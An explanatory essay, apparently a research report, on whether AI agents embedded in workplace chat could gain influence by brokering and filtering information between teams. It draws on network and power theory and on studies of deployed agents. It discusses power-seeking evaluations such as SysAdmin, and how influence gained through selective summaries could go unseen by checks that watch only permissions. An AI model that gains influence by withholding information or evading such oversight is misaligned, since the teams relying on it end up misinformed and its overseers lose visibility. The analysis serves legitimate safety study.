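# Could AI agents gain influence in organisations by controlling the flow of information?

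## AI agents that carry information between teams

An AI agent is a computer system, usually built around a large language model, that pursues a goal over many steps with little supervision. In 2026 several technology companies put such agents into workplace chat channels and shared documents. The agents pass on a good deal of information there by summarising discussions for people who missed them, answering questions about other people's work and notifying people whom a problem seems to affect. Researchers have found that people who connect otherwise separate groups in an organisation can gain influence that doesn't appear on the organisation chart. It is not yet known whether an AI agent could gain influence in the same way, without new permissions, money or computing power.

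Suppose a company has a payments engineering team and a customer support team that rarely talk to each other. An AI agent belongs to both teams' chat channels. Every morning it posts a summary of the engineers' discussions for the support team. When someone in support asks whether a refund bug has been fixed, the agent answers from the engineers' threads. When complaints pile up, it decides which engineer to message, if any. It has no authority to give either team orders, approve refunds or change release dates. But if its summary leaves out an engineer's doubts about Friday's release, support will probably tell customers they can count on the release.

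The company is fictional, but real companies already use agents of this kind. *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* (Qadri, Denton and colleagues, 2026) studied Team Agent, which Google placed in more than 20 of its own teams over five months. It summarised threads, answered questions, filed bug reports and sent private messages, sometimes without being asked. The 17 people interviewed relied on it to connect related projects and manage the flow of information within and across teams. It did not always alert the right people, and tagged one team's vice-president in 16 separate engineering bugs. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Tag* (2026) describes a commercial product that works in the chat program Slack. One setting lets it flag information from all the channels it has joined and follow up on threads that have gone quiet. OpenAI has a shared hub for work projects and agents, and is bringing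 ChatGPT to Slack and Microsoft Teams (Holt, *ChatGPT Space is a shared hub for work projects*, 2026).

### Agents, embedded agents and instances

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 products, notes that definitions of "agent" differ between fields. The index's own definition requires a system to work with little oversight, break a broad goal into steps, change its surroundings through tools (talking alone does not count) and cope with vague instructions. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers build agents by wrapping a model in software that gives it a memory, a web browser and the use of a computer, and the model then plans, acts and plans again.

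An embedded agent works continuously inside an organisation's chats, documents and systems and serves several people. Unlike a chatbot in one employee's browser tab, which replies only to that employee, it can choose whom to address. In *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (2026), researchers told a shared company assistant that it could reply in the channel where somebody addressed it, post in a different channel, message one person privately, or stay silent by calling a "wait" command. An embedded agent therefore has to decide, for each new message, who else should hear about it.

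How far an agent can carry information depends on which channels its memory covers. An instance is one running copy of an AI model, with its own memory and permissions. Google set up a separate instance of Team Agent for each team, but some teams connected a single instance to several chat spaces, including leaders-only channels and cross-team forums. One user worried that what it learned in a space of 20 people would surface in a space of 1,500. According to Anthropic's glossary for Claude Tag, notes from public channels go into a memory shared by the whole workspace, while notes from a private channel stay in that channel's own store. The agent in the payments case could therefore do its work if both teams used public channels, but mostly could not if each team used a private channel with a separate instance.

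### Members, ties, paths and groups

Network analysis describes an organisation as a set of members and the ties between them. In the payments case, the members are ten people and the agent, and a tie joins any two who regularly exchange information. A path is a chain of ties along which information can travel from one member to another. A group is a set of members with many ties to each other and few to anyone outside.

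Suppose a payments team has five engineers, a support team has five staff, and everyone talks to everyone within their own team. Of the 25 possible pairs between the teams, only one keeps in touch, because the two once shared an office. They have a direct tie, a link between two people that does not pass through the agent. The agent has a tie to all ten people. News from payments can then reach support through the two friends or through the agent, but if either friend resigns, only the agent can carry it. A member in the agent's position is a broker, someone through whom parties without a direct link exchange information or favours. Qadri and colleagues use similar language about Team Agent, whose tagging of people in tasks made it "an active node and manager of a network".

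### Influence without authority

Authority is the recognised right to decide or command. Influence is the difference that an actor makes to what others believe or decide, whether or not it intends to. Control of resources is the power to grant or refuse money, equipment or access. A finance director has all three, while a weather forecast has only influence. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) makes a similar distinction for whole societies, separating economic, authoritative and physical power from "epistemic" power, which is the ability to control data and information systems, and from narrative power. It suggests that AI's power is so far most evident in the epistemic and narrative kinds.

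Team Agent had little status among its users. One called it a "talkative intern" and another a "failing apprentice". Yet one engineer told interviewers about posting a design document in the team chat, where it got lost. A month later, a technical lead asked Team Agent for a good design document, and the agent produced that one. The lead approved it. The lead held the authority throughout and the agent gained nothing, but a decision that had stalled for a month went through. This is a single account from the person who benefited, so we can't infer from it how often such things happen, but it does show that this sort of influence can be welcome.

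### Why researchers look for acquisitions

Discussions of AI systems that seek power usually concern resources more tangible than information. The theory starts from the observation that some resources help with almost any goal. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) gives money, energy and computing power as examples, and offers a formal argument that agents with many different aims would have reason to gather them. The paper also treats information as worth gathering, but in the sense of information that improves the agent's own choices, which is different from controlling what other people learn.

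*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) follows the theory in defining power-seeking as self-preservation, acquiring resources and resisting interference. It expressly excludes political or economic power in the everyday sense.

Acquisitions are also practical to measure, because a tester can compare what an agent has before and after a task. *SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026) put seven models in charge of a simulated Linux computer and checked whether they took more permissions or resources than each task needed. A model told to create a read-only account for an auditor, for instance, would be flagged if it also gave itself full administrator rights. Across 2,800 tasks, the corrected rate of power-seeking ranged from zero to about 5 percent, depending on the model. The method caught every case when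 models were explicitly told to seek power, so the low rates do not come from an insensitive test. But an agent that summarises one team's work for another, as its users asked, takes nothing beyond what the task needs, so it would score zero on this measure however much the two teams came to rely on it.

Broader surveys of the risk consider more than resources. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists persuasion alongside earning or seizing money and computing power, and Uuk and colleagues include it among the eight properties they assess. But persuasion doesn't explain the payments case, where nobody persuades the support staff of anything and they never hear about the engineer's doubts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a closer match, "passive" loss of control, in which people undermine their own control by relying too heavily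 on AI for decisions. It then sets those scenarios aside to focus on systems that actively undermine oversight, as do Uuk and colleagues. The payments case doesn't quite fit passive loss of control either, because both teams still make all their own decisions and rely on the agent only to carry information between them.

What would growing influence look like if nothing changed hands? Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, models an AI that can only give advice. The share of a person's behaviour that follows the advice, written ε, changes from one round to the next:

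$$\varepsilon_{t+1} = (1-\delta)\,\varepsilon_t + \eta\,(1-\varepsilon_t)$$

Here δ is the rate at which reliance fades, and η is how much each message builds it up. If δ is 0.05 and η is 0.2, a person who begins by following 10 percent of the advice follows 27.5 percent after one round and about 41 percent after two, and the share levels off at 80 percent. The adviser's permissions stay the same throughout. Oberman calls this growth the adviser's "analogue of resource acquisition" and points out that a message can build reliance while recommending exactly what the person would have done anyway, so checking messages one at a time for unwanted steering would find nothing. The model is purely mathematical and covers one adviser and one person, not teams. It also leaves out people who use the advice to form their own plan, as a good colleague might do with a summary.

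### The argument in five premises

The case for taking this kind of influence seriously runs as follows.

1. Agents come to stand between groups that have few other links.
2. The groups come to depend on them for what passes.
3. What the agents pass on changes decisions.
4. The position strengthens as other links lapse.
5. Checks that watch only permissions and resources miss it.

Premise 1 holds only if organisations give agents access and memory that cross team boundaries, in places where people seldom talk directly. Some products already move in this direction. Anthropic's *Agent identity in Claude Tag* explains that someone with no access to a code repository can ask Claude to read it, provided the channel's settings allow this. That person may then rely on the agent to reach the code. The premise would fail if a map of real contacts showed that agents mostly serve single teams, or teams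 whose members already talk every day, and the rest of the argument would then have little basis.

In premise 2, dependence means needing something that another party controls and that is hard to get elsewhere, so heavy use alone is not enough. The obvious test is to switch the agent off for a week. If someone in support makes a phone call instead and work goes on much as before, the agent was only a convenience. The premise would also fail if people distrusted the agent. One of Team Agent's users learned early on "not to trust it" and began to ignore it.

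Premise 3 requires that a different summary of the same events would have led to a different decision. It fails if people read the original thread before they act, or if they would have made the same decision whatever the agent wrote. Counting the messages people were shown therefore doesn't establish whether the messages changed anyone's mind.

Premise 4, the claim about lapsing links, holds only if contact between the teams falls after the agent arrives, the agent causes the fall, and the agent's position matters more as a result. Steady contact would count against it, as would an agent whose introductions led people to talk directly. The Google study shows how easy it would be to misread the evidence. One user thought their team might be using its chat less since Team Agent joined, but others had moved sensitive conversations, such as those about hiring, into new side channels that the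 agent could not see. These were direct ties between people, so less use of the team chat need not mean less contact.

Premise 5 concerns oversight. Administrators of Claude Tag choose which tools and data the agent can reach in each channel, cap its spending and can read a log of what it has done. In the payments case, the agent's access and spending might look the same after a year as on the first day. Read narrowly, the premise is close to true by definition, because nobody can detect a change by checking permissions if the permissions stay the same. It is uncertain whether organisations check anything else. The agent's summaries remain in the channel and the threads it drew on also survive, so a reviewer could compare them and find the doubts about Friday that the summaries left out. If companies routinely did that, and also asked what the readers went on to decide, the premise would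 be false in practice.

An agent could still have influence if the links between teams did not lapse, though its influence might stay modest. If the links lapsed but oversight worked, that influence could still grow, but someone would be able to notice.

None of the five refers to the agent's goals. If it has any, they affect whose interests its influence serves, but it can have influence without them. One of Team Agent's users described a "bystander effect" in which the agent reacted to a call for help in a group chat, colleagues assumed that someone was dealing with the problem, and nobody answered. An agent can also leave out information unintentionally. *How Anthropic employees use Claude Tag* (Todorova, 2026) describes an employee who asked Claude for every product problem that enterprise customers had reported in the past week. Claude condensed about 120 raw findings into 37 issues,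 each with a link to its source, and found 15 more when she asked it to check its work. If she had stopped at the first list, her colleagues could have planned their week without knowing about those 15 problems, even though nobody had hidden them.

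## What makes an agent a broker

The agent in the payments case has ties to ten people, but so does an engineer who knows everyone else in a team of eleven. The difference is where their ties lead. *Network Structure of Advantage* (2012), by the sociologist Ronald Burt, compares two men, Robert and James, who each have six strong ties and one weak one. All of James's contacts belong to one group, so he tends to hear the same news several times. Robert can reach everyone in that group through friends of friends, but two of his ties lead into two other groups, so he hears from three groups.

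### Structural holes

Burt argues that people who work together develop jargon and stop spelling out what their colleagues already understand, so over time much of what they know makes little sense to outsiders. Burt calls such information "sticky". It rarely crosses a structural hole, which is a gap between two groups that have few or no direct links. Burt compares the hole to an insulator in an electric circuit. People on either side may know that the other group exists, but they are busy with their own work.

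Only the two friends bridge the structural hole between payments and support. Anyone else with ties on both sides has a brokerage position, a place in the network between parties who have few or no other links.

Such gaps are hard for people in the organisation to see. *Network Brokerage* (Kwon, Rondi and colleagues, 2020), a review of 170 studies, reports that most people tend to see ties in their network where there are holes. A manager could believe that the payments and support teams talk often when they rarely do, so asking managers is a poor way to check the first premise, that the agent stands between groups with few other links.

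### Information and control

*Structural Holes* (Burt, 1992), the book that introduced the theory, separates two kinds of benefit. Information benefits come from hearing about things early and from varied sources. Control benefits give the broker an advantage in negotiating between the parties. In an office, control mostly means deciding what passes between them, when, and in what words. Robert has both kinds of benefit. He learns early what each group is doing, and he can choose when to bring them together, which gives him a larger say in whose interests the meeting serves. He can also present himself differently to each group, because the groups don't compare what they see of him.

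A human broker usually gains both information and control, because someone who carries messages also remembers them. A software agent can have one without the other. A translation agent that keeps no memory between messages chooses the wording of everything that passes between two groups, but it learns nothing it could use later. An agent that reads every channel and reports only to the security team knows a lot about the payments and support teams, but it has no control over what they hear from each other.

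The payments agent has both benefits. On Wednesday it reads the engineer's doubts about Friday's release. Unless the two friends happen to talk, nobody in support can know about those doubts before Thursday's summary, and what support learns then depends on what the agent includes. The agent may have no use of its own for what it knows, so "benefit" here means only what the position makes possible.

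Brokers also gain little from their position if the people on either side refuse to deal with them. Burt says that would-be brokers need acceptance, which depends on their competence, trustworthiness and sense of propriety, and that job rank and status are visible signs of these qualities. An agent has no rank, so its acceptance probably depends on how often it has been right and on the employer having installed it.

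### Five roles

The sociologists Gould and Fernandez (1989) classified brokers by the groups to which the broker and the two parties it connects belong, which gives five possible combinations. LibreTexts' *Brokerage*, a textbook chapter by Robert Hanneman and Mark Riddle, describes how an analyst finds every case where one member can pass information to another through a third, and notes which group each of the three belongs to.

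| Role | Who belongs with whom | Workplace example |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | Sender, broker and receiver share a group | A payments engineer tells a new colleague what their team's database specialist decided |
| Gatekeeper | Broker and receiver share a group; the sender is outside it | A support manager reads the legal department's bulletins and forwards some to her staff |
| Representative | Sender and broker share a group; the receiver is outside it | The head of payments reports the engineers' progress to support |
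| Consultant | Sender and receiver share a group; the broker is outside it | A visiting trainer tells one salesperson how another closes deals |
| Liaison | All three belong to different groups | A project manager from head office carries requests from support to payments |

An agent's role depends on whether people count it as a member of a team, even if its messages stay the same. The agent passes Thursday's summary from payments to support. If everyone regards it as part of payments, it is a representative. If the support manager set it up and treats it as one of her staff, it is a gatekeeper. If it belongs to the IT department, it is a liaison, and if the analyst treats the whole product division as one group, it is a coordinator.

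An employee's team is usually clear from the payroll. An agent's team could be defined by who pays for it, whose channels it reads or whom people believe it works for, and these criteria may give different answers. *The Organizational Behavior of Agentic AI* (2026) observes that designers already speak of agent teams and manager agents, and warns that such language can mislead. The team people assign an agent to may affect how much they trust it. Support staff who see the agent as the engineers' representative may be sceptical of its cheerful summary. If they see it as their own gatekeeper, they may assume it would have warned them of any problems.

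Gould and Fernandez's scheme allows each member only one group, but an agent might belong to both teams. Kwon and colleagues describe a later proposal by David Krackhardt for brokers who belong to two close-knit groups and are the only link between them. These brokers have less freedom than the usual broker because both groups watch them and expect loyalty. The payments agent nearly fits this description. But the groups can restrain a broker only if they see what it does, and the support team does not read the engineers' threads, so it would have little chance of noticing that the agent had left something out.

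### Holding the position and using it

These roles are defined by a person's position in a network, which reveals little about what they do there. Hanneman and Riddle caution against reading too much intention into the roles, since dividing any connected population into groups will produce brokers, even if the division is random. Research has still focused on position. Of the studies that Kwon and colleagues reviewed, 115 treated brokerage as structure and only 23 as behaviour. The reviewers think the position is necessary for brokerage but does not by itself lead anyone to act.

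Brokering is what a broker does with the position, such as relaying, withholding, translating or introducing. An agent that reads both teams' channels and never posts anything has the position but does no brokering. Withholding is harder to identify because it also looks like silence. It seems reasonable to count an omission as brokering when the receivers rely on the agent to tell them that sort of thing. The support staff assume the morning summary covers whatever matters about the release, so leaving out the engineer's doubts counts as brokering. The agent's silence on Thursday would not count if it had never posted summaries.

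An agent can also act like a broker without holding a broker's position. For example, it might tell one of the two friends that the other has just fixed a refund bug. This may be useful, but the friend could have heard it from the other over lunch. Kwon and colleagues note that a broker's advantage largely disappears once all three parties have ties to one another, and that Burt prefers to call what remains third-party influence.

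### Keeping people apart and introducing them

Burt's 1992 book borrowed the term *tertius gaudens*, Latin for "the third who benefits", for someone who profits from standing between two parties in conflict, such as a buyer who plays two suppliers against each other. The tactic depends on the uncertainty that arises when no one has absolute authority in the relationship being negotiated.

The opposite figure is the *tertius iungens*, "the third who joins". *Social Networks, the Tertius Iungens Orientation, and Involvement in Innovation* (Obstfeld, 2005) uses the term for people who introduce strangers or help acquaintances work together. Obstfeld studied them in an engineering division of a car manufacturer.

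Kwon and colleagues object to the word *gaudens*, since people can also benefit from making introductions. They prefer *tertius separans*, "the third who separates", which describes what the broker does without assuming a motive. That makes it the more useful term for software. An agent that answers all of support's questions itself, without naming the engineer who knows the answer, keeps support and engineering apart whether or not it gains anything.

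Separation can take two forms. The broker can carry information between the parties, as the morning summary does, or arrange matters so that they never need to talk. The agent would be doing the second if it collected both teams' free dates and set the release day itself. Kwon and colleagues give the example of a Federal Reserve Bank, through which smaller banks in a city settle transactions that they would otherwise have to settle with each other.

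Introductions also differ in whether the broker stays involved. The agent could reply, "Priya wrote the refund code", add her to the thread and drop out. Obstfeld calls a broker like this a brief iungens, whose importance fades after the introduction. In the sustained version, the broker remains essential. Support might, for example, need the agent to translate Priya's explanations. Only the brief kind clearly works against the fourth premise, that the agent's position strengthens as other links lapse.

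In some of the studies in the review, the same broker kept people apart for one task and connected them for the next. According to others, keeping people apart works better in competitive markets with few ties, and connecting them works better in cooperative settings with many. If that also holds for AI agents, an agent inside a single company should usually introduce people to each other. Whether it does may depend largely on its instructions and on whether users would rather get a quick answer than a colleague's name.

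### Hard cases

A broker passes information between unconnected parties and has discretion over what it passes on. It selects, rewords or redirects the information, so a different broker in the same position might have passed on something else. An intermediary without that discretion, such as a telephone wire, is a channel. In *Power and Control in Complex Networks*, Abeltino, Bacaloni and colleagues (2026) similarly describe the position as one that allows its holder to control, filter or facilitate exchange.

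A stricter definition could require a broker to have goals of its own. *How Knowledge Brokers Shape the Evidence-Based Policy Landscape* (Rubin, Heesen and colleagues, 2025) models the people between scientists and policymakers as agents with their own goals and incentives, rather than as the passive intermediaries they are usually taken to be. But requiring goals would exclude an agent that leaves out the engineer's doubts merely because it writes short summaries, even though support would be just as badly informed.

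**A shared document** is a channel, because the people who wrote it chose what to include and everyone who opens it finds the same text. It still belongs on the map, because two teams that never talk may both depend on it. *Two-Mode Brokerage in Policy Networks* maps water policy in a Californian river delta with two kinds of node, one for organisations and one for the policy institutions in which they take part. A map of an office could likewise have one kind of node for people and another for documents. If an agent writes the summary at the top of the document and most people read no further, the agent is a broker, though the document is still a channel.

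A ticket queue that hands each complaint to the next free engineer is a channel. So is one that sends every message containing "refund" to payments, although the employee who wrote that rule has some lasting influence over who hears what. If a language model reads each complaint and judges who should see it, the model is a broker. This definition is stricter than that of Kwon and colleagues, who count a clearing bank as a broker even though it may simply follow its rules. A purely structural definition would also count both queues as brokers.

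A search engine is a borderline case. It selects information by ranking it, so a company search tool that puts a release plan above an engineer's worried message affects what the support team will read. This makes it a limited broker. It acts only when somebody asks, and it returns the original with the author's name on it, so the searcher can talk to the author. It becomes much more of a broker if it writes an answer and people stop opening the links.

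An executive assistant is a broker for some people but not others. The assistant decides which memos the chief executive sees first and who gets a meeting, usually without authority over anything the memos discuss. Those decisions matter a great deal to a junior manager with no other route to the chief executive, but a board member who has the chief executive's mobile number can ignore them. An AI agent that manages a calendar would be in the same position if it had some discretion over whom to fit in.

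**An agent that assigns work to other agents** has authority over them, but it is a broker only if they can't reach each other directly. *MiniCorp* (2026) describes a firm staffed by AI agents, including a chief executive. The quality engineer could detect defects, but only the supply chain agent had the authority to put a faulty batch on hold. The two therefore wrote to each other directly, with 704 messages in one direction and 595 in the other, so the chief executive was not a broker between them.

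Designers can easily make an agent a broker by restricting which agents can contact each other. In the simulated consultancy of *AI Organizations are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (2026), manager, specialist and intern agents email only those on their contact lists, and the experimenters decide how many connections there are. If every other agent's list contained only the manager, the manager would be the broker for every exchange between them.

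### Ten instances of one model

Now suppose the company gives each of ten teams its own instance of the same model and confines each instance to that team's channels, much as Google did with Team Agent. Are the instances one broker or ten?

Kwon and colleagues excluded studies of nonhuman networks, so their review doesn't settle whether an AI agent can be a broker. But Burt points out that the dots on a network map can stand for people, organisations or whole cities, depending on what one wants to explain, so his theory allows some choice about what to count.

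Whether the ten instances count as one broker or several depends on their memory and message routes, not on the name of the model. If their memories are separate, they are ten separate members for the purpose of tracing how information travels. Each could be a coordinator within its own team, but none is a broker between teams unless the instances can message each other. If they can, the payments instance acts as a representative and the support instance as a gatekeeper. Information then passes through two brokers in a row, and either could drop the engineer's doubts. If all ten instances can read and write one shared memory, it makes more sense to treat them as a single broker.

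The shared model does affect how alike the instances' choices are. If the model tends to cut tentative remarks from summaries, all ten teams will lose them, even though no instance knows what the others are doing. Ten human assistants would probably make more varied mistakes. So the model could have a consistent influence across the company without brokering between any two teams.

Scoring brokers is harder when two instances of the same model both connect payments with support. Hanneman and Riddle describe two methods, which are to give each broker full credit for the link or to split the credit equally. Splitting is sensible for two people, since either can resign and leave the other in place. It could mislead for the two instances, because both disappear if the supplier withdraws the model.

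### From brokering AI's output to AI as the broker

Before language models, researchers writing about AI and brokers usually meant human brokers. An "algorithmic broker" was an employee who explained a system's output to colleagues who had to use it. *In the Land of the Blind, the One-Eyed Man Is King* (2022) reports a 31-month study of such employees at the Dutch police, which had introduced an algorithm to predict crime. Intelligence officers were asked to translate its predictions for police management. They began as messengers, became interpreters and ended as curators, gaining influence at each stage. Because they couldn't work out how the algorithm reached its predictions, they eventually substituted their own judgments.

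Wohlschlegel, Jussupow and colleagues (2025) ask in *Rethinking Knowledge Brokerage* whether a language model can broker knowledge between people. Their case study covered experts in the research and development department of a large multinational science and technology company. The experts regularly used a language model built for their field. The preliminary findings describe three practices through which the model was changing how the experts dealt with one another. It helped with simple recall of knowledge, made it possible to approach other experts, and served as a simulated counterpart.

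These practices would affect a structural hole differently. Helping someone approach an expert resembles the role of Obstfeld's *tertius iungens* and could produce a direct tie. Recall could save people from having to ask a colleague, which is convenient but removes a reason to talk. The simulated counterpart is the oddest case, because the model replaces the second person. If its replies draw on what colleagues have written, it still passes on their knowledge. But if they come only from its general training, two parties are not exchanging anything, and "broker" is probably the wrong word.

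The study covers one department and people who already used the model regularly, so it can show that these practices occur but not how common they are elsewhere. The Dutch case has a longer record. The officers' influence grew while their formal task was still to translate the algorithm's output, which is relevant to agents too.

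## Why dependence gives a broker power

The Dutch intelligence officers would probably have gained much less influence if police managers could have understood the algorithm's predictions themselves. Between 1962 and 1972, sociologists worked out much of the theory behind this kind of dependence, writing about secretaries, hospital attendants, breweries and a company that was buying a computer.

### Power as the other side's dependence

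Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, objected to the habit of calling people powerful without saying over whom. Someone may dominate one colleague and defer to another, so Emerson treats power as a property of a relationship. A's power over B is the amount of resistance from B that A could overcome, and it equals B's dependence on A:

$$P_{AB} = D_{BA}$$

B depends more on A the more B cares about goals that A can help or hinder, and less the more easily B can reach those goals elsewhere. Alternatives count for less when they take more time, effort or money, so a route that takes half a day to use is only a partial alternative. Emerson gives no formula for combining the importance of the goals with the availability of alternatives, which he regards as a question for research.

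Support also has power over the agent, equal to the agent's dependence on support. The agent's power advantage is the difference between the two dependences. Support needs news of releases every day and gets nearly all of it from the agent, while the agent needs only a little from support, such as details of complaints, to finish its own tasks. On an invented scale, if support's dependence is 5 and the agent's is 1, the agent has an advantage of 4. The engineers depend on the agent less because they can see many faults in their own logs before any customer complains. The agent therefore has less power over them than over support, even though it has five ties to each team.

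The stronger party can gain power this way without wanting it or even noticing it. Emerson imagines two children who have only each other to play with and who take turns choosing the game. A third child moves into the neighbourhood and befriends one of them. That child now has an alternative playmate and the other does not. Emerson expects the child with the new friend to start getting their way more often, perhaps without any of the three understanding why.

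Emerson's definition of power doesn't fully fit an AI agent. He says A's power over B shows only when A demands something B would rather not do. The payments agent demands nothing, and support can't resist an omission it doesn't know about. Dependence still matters, because a team with other sources would have heard about the engineer's doubts anyway. But the agent gains influence rather than power in Emerson's sense, because it has no resistance to overcome.

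Emerson's account of authority suggests why such influence might be hard to limit. In his account, the group that grants authority also sets its limits. A dean can make a lecturer hand in grades on time because the rest of the faculty supports the demand. If the dean told the lecturer to polish the dean's car, the faculty would side with the lecturer. Nobody granted the payments agent influence over what support tells customers, so probably nobody has thought about how to limit it.

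### Restoring the balance

Emerson thought that unequal relationships were unstable because the stronger party tends to use its advantage, and the weaker one then looks for relief. Some kinds of relief leave the imbalance unchanged. In what Emerson calls cost reduction, the weaker party changes its values so that meeting the demands is less painful. For example, if support staff stopped wanting the detail that the summaries leave out, or learned to write their own messages in the style the agent handles best, they would be more comfortable but just as dependent on the agent.

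Four "balancing operations" change the dependence itself. The simplest is withdrawal, in which the weaker party comes to care less about what the other controls. If support stopped promising customers release dates, it would need news about Friday less, though customers might object.

Support could also find alternatives, such as ringing an engineer, reading the original threads or starting a weekly meeting with payments. A meeting that cut support's dependence from 5 to 3 would halve the agent's advantage. Emerson expected people to look for alternatives often. For example, builders who all borrow from one lender are ready to welcome another, as two children who both depend on a third are to make friends with each other. He concluded that power networks "tend to achieve closure". This is nearly the opposite of the fourth premise, that the agent's position strengthens as other links lapse.

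Emerson's reasoning may not carry over to agents, however. People move towards closure because meeting someone's demands is a strain. A lender who raises interest rates gives builders a reason to look elsewhere, but a support team has little reason to do so when an agent answers politely within seconds, even if its answers are incomplete. The theory can't settle whether direct ties do lapse, so that requires evidence about workplaces.

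Another operation is to give the stronger party status, so that it has more to lose from the relationship. Groups do this with titles, money and praise, and praise is popular because it is easy to give. Praise would presumably have no lasting effect on the payments agent. The nearest equivalent is to change the agent's instructions so that it gives more weight to keeping support well informed. A support manager might have the access to do that, but her staff probably don't.

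Lastly, the weaker parties can form a coalition. Emerson distinguishes this from closing the network. When payments and support talk directly, each can get information without the agent, whereas in a coalition they confront it together. The two teams might tell the IT department that they will both stop using the agent unless its summaries flag unresolved doubts. This would put pressure on the people who configure the agent, since the agent doesn't need the teams in the way a lender needs borrowers.

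Emerson briefly mentions two experiments, which found that people conformed more to a group the more they had invested in it, and less if other groups accepted them. Both results agree with his account of dependence, but they concern people's relations with groups of people. Later researchers tested the theory more directly in exchange experiments.

### Power without rank

Also in 1962, the sociologist David Mechanic asked why secretaries, hospital attendants and prison inmates have power that their rank doesn't explain. He argued that it comes from access to, and control over, persons, information and "instrumentalities", meaning the equipment, money and facilities that others need for their work. A secretary might decide who sees the director, know which contracts are about to expire and keep the key to the supply room.

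The payments agent mostly controls information. It also has some control over access to persons, because it chooses which engineer to message about a complaint. It would control an instrumentality if it could read a code repository on behalf of people who have no access themselves, as Claude Tag can.

Mechanic's exploratory paper lists many conditions that could give people of low rank more power. Effort and interest most clearly favour an agent, because whoever does the tedious work makes small choices along the way. Nobody in support wants to read every engineering thread, so the team gives the job to an agent, which then also chooses what to include. Mechanic also lists exchange, and this arrangement is a kind of exchange, although the team may not see it as one.

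Skill is a more doubtful advantage. Models summarise quickly, but Google's Team Agent repeatedly tagged a vice-president in engineering bugs, a mistake that a competent secretary would not repeat. Attractiveness is also on the list, and an agent's pleasant manner may help it with some users and annoy others.

Commitment and the willingness to use power are harder to apply to AI agents, because both require motives. A secretary who never wanted anything from her position might never exploit it. An AI agent can have influence without wanting anything, so these two conditions matter mainly for the deliberate use of power.

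Length of service can favour either people or AI agents. A secretary who has worked somewhere for twenty years remembers why a strange rule exists. A new instance of an AI agent has no such memories, but it can read several years of saved threads in an afternoon. If enough people resign, its records may go back further than anyone's memory, though the company can erase those records with one command.

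Mechanic's sources of power include centrality, which the payments agent clearly has, and what he calls a duality of power structures. Hospitals, for example, have a medical and an administrative chain of command, and an attendant who answers to both may be able to play one off against the other. An agent that serves two teams with different managers is in a similar position, but whoever wrote its instructions has probably already decided which manager takes priority.

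What people consider legitimate also matters. Support staff may accept the agent's summaries because their employer installed it, but object if it starts deciding which complaints deserve attention. The last condition on the list is how replaceable a person is, and an AI agent looks weakest on that one.

### Coping with uncertainty for others

In *A Strategic Contingencies' Theory of Intraorganizational Power* (1971), Hickson, Hinings and colleagues shifted attention from individuals to departments and looked for the source of power in the division of labour. In his short 1989 memoir of the project, *Power and Uncertainty in Organizations*, Hickson traces the theory to the French sociologist Michel Crozier's suggestion that power goes to those who can control areas of uncertainty. The team added ideas from Mechanic and from Joan Woodward, who studied industrial organisation.

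According to the theory, a department gains power if it copes with uncertainty for other departments, is central to the organisation's work, and is hard to replace. Together, these conditions give it control over things the other departments depend on, which the theory calls strategic contingencies. A department that faces uncertainty must also cope with it to gain power. For example, a purchasing department with unreliable suppliers gains power over the factory only if it keeps the materials coming.

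The researchers tested the theory in small breweries and then in packaging factories, which they chose because every firm had the same easily understood departments. Hickson remembered the results as clear, and suspected that the theory became popular because it put the "intuitively obvious" into a usable form. Later work was less favourable. Saunders (1990), in *The Strategic Contingencies Theory of Power*, used questionnaires and interviews with 54 administrators at five universities and found partial support for a modified version. Clegg, in *A sociological critique of an organizational theory of power*, argued that the theory was open to the same kinds of criticism as earlier "contingency" models.

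In the payments case, support doesn't know each morning whether refunds will work on Friday, and the summary helps it cope with that uncertainty by giving it something to plan around. *Power and the Design and Implementation of Accounting and Control Systems* (Markus and Pfeffer, 1981) points out that accounting systems absorb uncertainty in this way, because their standard procedures let work continue when the situation is ambiguous. A confident summary would do the same whether or not the engineers were confident. So support could come to rely more on an agent that left out doubts, at least until a release went badly wrong.

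Markus and Pfeffer also describe a welfare agency where an automated case-tracking system increased the power of the administrators who controlled it. The system did not make the agency more efficient, but the administrators gained power because outside funders took the system itself as evidence of good performance. The managers who install an AI agent could likewise gain more power from it than the agent does.

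### How a gatekeeper steered a computer purchase

Andrew Pettigrew's *Information Control as a Power Resource* (1972) examined a broker who used this kind of dependence while a firm, given the pseudonym Brian Michaels, was choosing a new computer. Pettigrew calls him a gatekeeper, in the general sense of someone who controls what information gets through. The board of directors had the authority to decide. Below it, programmers and systems analysts competed to influence the choice, while rival manufacturers tried to win the order. Clark's *Theorising organisational power and politics* (1978) summarises the longer account of the case in Pettigrew's 1973 book.

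Pettigrew wanted to measure filtering, so he combined "reactive" and "unobtrusive" methods. In reactive methods, such as interviews, people know that someone is studying them. Unobtrusive methods, such as counting what old memos mention, don't depend on their cooperation. The combination is sensible because a gatekeeper who slants information for the board may also slant his answers to a researcher. Pettigrew collected data on information passing within the firm and between the firm and outside organisations, and spent time as a participant observer in its Management Services Department.

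Markus and Pfeffer report that the gatekeeper's place in the flow of information allowed him to influence the decision in favour of the computer he preferred. Pettigrew links this to the novelty of the purchase, since an innovative decision is uncertain and uncertainty leaves more room for filtering information. Few boards in the 1960s knew enough about computers to notice if a report left something out, whereas directors who had bought the same model of van every year for a decade would spot a gap in a report on vans.

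A later paper, *The Industrial Purchasing Decision as a Political Process* (1975), follows four computer purchases by a large organisation in England between 1957 and 1968, with a contract that eventually reached £3.5 million. Here too, gatekeepers could shape the outcome to suit their position in the firm's politics. The suppliers differed in their access to the firm's powerful people and in how well they understood how it worked. In Emerson's terms, a supplier that could reach the directors directly would have depended less on any gatekeeper.

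Clark admired the study but thought it made the board too passive. In Pettigrew's account, the directors make the decision while the people below them lobby, and the directors seem to have no alliances of their own. The account also centres on three individuals, which Clark suspects is partly because Pettigrew was based in Management Services. If Pettigrew had been based with the directors, he might have found that they had other reasons for their choice. It is hard to tell from one case whether the board would have bought the same machine if the information had not been filtered.

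The gatekeeper in Pettigrew's case also preferred one outcome. The payments agent, as described so far, does not, so its omissions would probably not all favour one side. The case is good evidence that a board with formal authority can depend on someone who controls its information, but weaker evidence about what happens when the gatekeeper has no stake in the result.

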